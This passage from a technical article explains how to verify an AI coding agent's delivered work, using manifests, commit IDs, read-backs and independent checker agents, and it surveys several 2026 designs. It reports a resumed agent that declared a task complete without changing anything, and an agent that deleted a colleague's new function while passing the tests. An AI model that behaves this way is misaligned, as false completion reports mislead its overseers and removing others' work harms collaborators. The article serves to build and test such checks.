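A *stash* is a set of changes that Git has put aside without adding to a branch. `git status` covers only the current folder, so the checker repeats it in every worktree on the list. Here it prints `?? timezones.py`, which means the file exists but Git isn't tracking it. The 36 tests passed for the agent because the file was in the agent's folder.

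The checker records that both files exist, that only `dates.py` arrived, and that the agent needs to commit and push the other one. This will create a new commit, so the checker must then repeat the process from the manifest onwards.

| What the checker reads | Result that stops acceptance |
|---|---|
| State of the pull request | It closed or merged before the agent's last push |
| Latest commit on the pull request | Its ID differs from the one in the manifest |
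| List of changed files | A file from the manifest is missing, or there is an unexplained extra one |
| Tests in the fresh copy | They fail, don't start or find nothing to run |
| Both saved IDs, read again just before merging | Either has changed since the tests ran |

A clean result covers only the pull request's own version of the code. To test that version together with main, the checker can fetch `pull/112/merge`, a trial merge that GitHub prepares when the two don't conflict.

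### Reading the result where it is stored

The same procedure works for tasks that don't use Git, but the checker has to find out which system holds the real result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends reading the result from the system that owns the data. That means inspecting the database after a change to its structure, or querying the cloud service after a change to its settings. Asking the agent to describe its work again adds no independent evidence.

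Jarmak relays one practitioner's account of an agent that resumed a task from an earlier attempt. That attempt had left a nearly complete checklist and no uncommitted files, but it had changed nothing. The new agent ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete, also without changing anything. Comparing the commit IDs from before and after the work would have shown that no commit existed.

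*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent system that checks documents by opening the saved file from disk and reading its cell values, fonts and layout. This keeps the system from mistaking unsaved changes on screen for a saved result.

*StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, includes a more independent check. When the main agent tries to finish, a second agent receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but none of the first agent's messages or plans. The second agent has to find the file or record that the task names, and it can't edit anything. It rejects evidence that comes only from a side file the first agent created. If the result is incomplete, the first agent has up to three rounds to correct it.

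Withholding the first agent's messages prevents a confident report from influencing the second agent, but the second agent then has to search for the result. A manifest removes the need to search. However, the second agent may look only where the manifest points, so it should compare the manifest with the target the operator wrote down at the start.

A read-back can also come too early, because an email or database change may take a few seconds to appear. If the checker treats the delay as a failure, the agent could send the same message twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore lets each check return true, false or unknown. The checks only read data, so repeating one is safe.

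The third result is also useful when a check can't run. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tells its AI verifier that "a check that didn't run proves nothing". If a tool or password is missing, the verifier must report the work as unverified and explain why.

### Four published designs

Several publications build parts of this procedure into software. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent system that enforces delivery manifests. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties test results to commits. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence from the running product before a release counts as complete. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores agents partly on whether their evidence is up to date.

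| Design | Failure it addresses | Comparison with a version that lacks the check |
|---|---|---|
| *Apodex 1.1* | A draft, an empty file or an old file passes for the final result | None reported for the manifest |
| Du and colleagues | A test of one commit serves as evidence for another | None; every team in the study had the check |
| Pang and colleagues | An accepted request to deploy passes for a deployment | None; they describe its use at one company |
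| Huang and colleagues | An agent relies on outdated evidence or removes a colleague's work | None; it is a scoring rule, not a remedy |

**Apodex** gives agents one folder for drafts and another, `/outputs`, for final results. Only one agent session at a time may publish, and it must list the exact paths it will deliver. The built-in file and shell tools block writes to any other path in `/outputs`, except a scratch area that doesn't count as delivery.

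When the session gets this permission, the system takes a snapshot of the folder. At the end, it compares each listed file with the snapshot, so an empty file or an unchanged one from an earlier round doesn't count. It also checks the agent's final answer for claims about files that aren't on the list. These checks don't show that a file's contents are correct. Apodex's benchmark tables compare different models, and compare single agents with teams, so they can't show how much the manifest helps.

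**Relic** is a system in which teams of coding agents propose rules for working together, and software enforces the rules they adopt. Each automatic test result records the commit tested and the state of main at the time. A new push to the pull request voids the result, and a change to main can make it outdated.

Du and colleagues ran a controlled comparison between teams that could adopt rules and similar teams that couldn't. Teams that could adopt rules completed 19.76% of the groups of related requirements on the main branch, compared with 14.06% for the others. Both kinds of team had test results tied to specific commits, so the comparison didn't test the effect of those results, and the gain came from the rest of the system.

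One example shows that binding results to commits isn't enough to get work delivered. A team without adopted rules produced 168 accepted code changes but merged only two pull requests. It ran the automatic tests 651 times on 12 commits, including 162 times on one of them. None of the 35 final test cases passed on main. The Relic team on the same project merged 76 pull requests and passed 28 of the 35 cases. Du and colleagues selected this project for close study, so the contrast isn't typical.

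Another of their experiments suggests that handoff checks should be built into the software, not just written in the agent's instructions. Agents completed 15.03% of the requirement groups in 30 runs where they could still adopt and read rules but no software enforced them, compared with 22.20% in matching runs with enforcement.

**Loop Engineering** comes from MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. MewDesign's deployment system starts when another program calls a *webhook*, a web address that triggers an action. A success code from the webhook shows only that the system accepted the request. MewDesign once received one before the running version had changed, and it now checks which version is running and whether it works. The earlier case, where a healthy result belonged to an old commit, had the same gap.

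An audit in July 2026 found five pull requests that had reached a test release. Three went ahead, each with evidence from the running service, and two stopped before merging. In one later case, a review led to a new commit after the tests and approval. The system discarded the earlier test results and approval, and blocked reuse of those results for the new commit. Pang and colleagues present this as evidence that the approach is feasible. They had no comparison group, and they didn't deliberately interrupt the system to test its recovery.

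**SWE-Shift** changes a coding task while an agent is working on it, for example by having a colleague edit the same code. To pass, the agent must satisfy every requirement that applies to the task, including some that ordinary tests don't cover:

- The task's tests pass on the final version.
- Valid work by other people is still there.
- The agent looked at the current state after the change and before its next edit.
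- It looked again after its last edit.

In one task, an agent removed a function that a colleague had just added and still passed all 39 original tests. In another, the original tests also passed, but the run failed, partly because the agent edited the code without rechecking the current evidence.

All 17 systems scored zero on the ten scenarios where evidence became outdated. But to score on a scenario, a system had to succeed both with and without the change, and GPT-5.6 Sol also failed without the change in the two such scenarios that Huang and colleagues describe in detail. The zeros therefore can't all be due to outdated evidence.

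In a separate experiment that came closer to testing a remedy, Huang and colleagues told five systems about the change, showed them the current state and removed the earlier conversation. Together, these steps raised the overall score by 6 to 9 percentage points, but the best system still scored only 17.54%.

### An overnight job that always reported work

A faulty handoff check can be worse than none because people stop checking for themselves. *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (Yuvanelis, 2026) describes a scheduled job that starts coding assistants at night, pushes their commits and writes a report for the morning. One report began by describing the night as quiet, then stated twelve times that an assistant had committed work but the push had failed.

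No assistant had run. The assistant's program file had moved the day before, so each attempt to launch it ended with a "not found" error. The false reports came about as follows:

1. The job gave each assistant a new branch.
2. After the assistant's process ended, the job compared the branch's latest commit with its *upstream*, the remote branch it was supposed to match.
3. A new branch has no upstream yet, so Git returned an error.
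4. The script hid the error and used the word "none" in place of a commit ID.
5. A commit ID never equals "none", so the script concluded that there was unpushed work.
6. It tried to push from a folder that wasn't allowed to push, and reported the failure.

The same line had appeared after twelve real coding runs two nights earlier. Yuvanelis hadn't noticed the problem then because the report was plausible when the assistants had worked. The problem became clear only on a night when they did nothing and the check still gave the same result.

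The repaired script saves the branch's commit ID before the assistant starts and compares it afterwards. If the ID hasn't changed and the run took less than 30 seconds, the script reports a failed start. Yuvanelis tested both versions with three simple commands in place of the assistant:

| Command | Old check | Repaired check |
|---|---|---|
| One that doesn't exist | Committed work, failed push | Failed start |
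| One that makes a commit | Committed work, failed push | Commit found |
| One that starts and ends immediately without an error | Committed work, failed push | Failed start |

The last result is still wrong because the command did start. A more serious gap for lost work is that the repair reads only commits, so an assistant that edits files for an hour without committing appears to have changed nothing.

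A test with a known stray artifact would reveal that gap. The commands below, which should run in a disposable copy of a repository, leave work in three places:

```
echo one > stray-1.txt
git stash push --include-untracked --message "stray stash"
echo two > stray-2.txt
git worktree add -b stray-branch ../stray
git -C ../stray commit --allow-empty --message "stray commit"
```

A good search for leftovers should list a stash, an untracked file and an unpushed commit when these have been added to a copy of the repository, and none of them when the copy is untouched. The checker also needs a run on a correct delivery, because a checker that rejects everything would pass the other two tests.

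Benchmark designers use similar trials. Du and colleagues require the tests that agents can see to fail on the untouched starting code. Huang and colleagues also require a repair based on outdated information to fail and a second valid solution, which works differently from the first, to pass. The second solution guards against false negatives, since a check built around one reference answer may reject every other correct one.

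### Corrupting records on purpose

Planting files is a way to test whether a check detects stray work. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether grading software detects errors in the record of a run. The agents booked clinic appointments and approved insurance claims while details changed in the background. The team copied the records of finished runs, altered some of the copies and ran the grading software on them. Some alterations changed the timing, so that an update seemed to happen before the agent had seen the old value.

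The results depended heavily on who designed the alterations:

| | Cases designed from the written rules | Cases designed and built by an outside AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted records caught | 24 of 26 | 25 of 39 |
| Corrupted records accepted as clean | 0 of 26 | 12 of 39 |
| Valid records rejected | 0 of 10 | 3 of 16 |

In both sets, two corrupted records received no verdict. For the first set, an AI model that hadn't seen the grading code designed the cases, but the team built them. For the second, an agent running Google's Gemini wrote both the cases and the program that produced them. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of that agent's expected verdicts but kept the original figures, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the test.

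An operator who plants only failures they have already thought of will probably get a result closer to the first column, so it would be better for someone else to choose some of the hiding places.

The first set also shows why a grader needs to read more than the final result. The software's outcome-only check caught 10 of the 26 corrupted records. During development, the team's audits of its own system found 11 defects, seven of which had already affected the code behind a recorded verdict on a model.

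### Costs, stale results and false alarms

Comparing two commit IDs takes a second, but running a full test suite can take an hour. In Du and colleagues' study, teams with enforced rules used an average of 7.26 million tokens per run, about 70% more than teams without them. That figure includes proposing and revising rules as well as checking work. Some of the extra work also saves effort later. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, agents that took over another agent's task needed far fewer steps when they had notes.

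People's time can cost more than computing. In one release at MewDesign, almost nine hours passed between the written plan and the final test evidence, including time spent waiting for people. The first approval contained extra words and didn't match the required format, and one that did arrived about two hours later. For a small change that is easy to reverse, an operator might reasonably check only the latest commit and the list of files.

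Test results also go out of date when main changes. At FastRender's peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, a ten-minute test would finish roughly 170 commits behind main, so a rule that requires a new test after every change to main would never accept anything. Such a project could test and merge changes one at a time, or test a fixed snapshot, as Lin proposes. Relying on an old result because only other files have changed would be risky, since changes that merge without a conflict can still fail together.

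Some tests also give different results on the same code. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects, where developers reran 3.2% of automatic builds and about two-thirds of those reruns changed the outcome. Developers tend to rerun results they distrust, so rerunning every build would probably change a much smaller share of outcomes. Jarmak recommends recording every attempt. If a checker reruns the tests until they pass and saves only the last result, a faulty change gets several chances to pass, much as a faulty solution is more likely to pass when an evaluator searches many candidates.

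Most handoffs are complete, so even a check with a low error rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 handoffs are incomplete. If a check catches 45 of them and wrongly stops 5% of the other 950, or about 48, more than half of its 93 alarms are false. Old stashes and build files would cause many of these, just as the detector for unfaithful reports flagged a routine file that the agent hadn't looked for. With a list of leftovers from before the agent started, the checker can report only new ones.

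These checks can't determine where the work should have gone if the operator never said. *StateAct*'s second agent, for example, looks for the result that the task names, so it would have to guess if the task named none. The agent doing the work can instead propose a target in its manifest before it begins, and the operator can confirm or correct it. If nobody asks until the work is finished, the checker can still report where the result is, but it would be unfair to give the agent a FAIL for putting it there.
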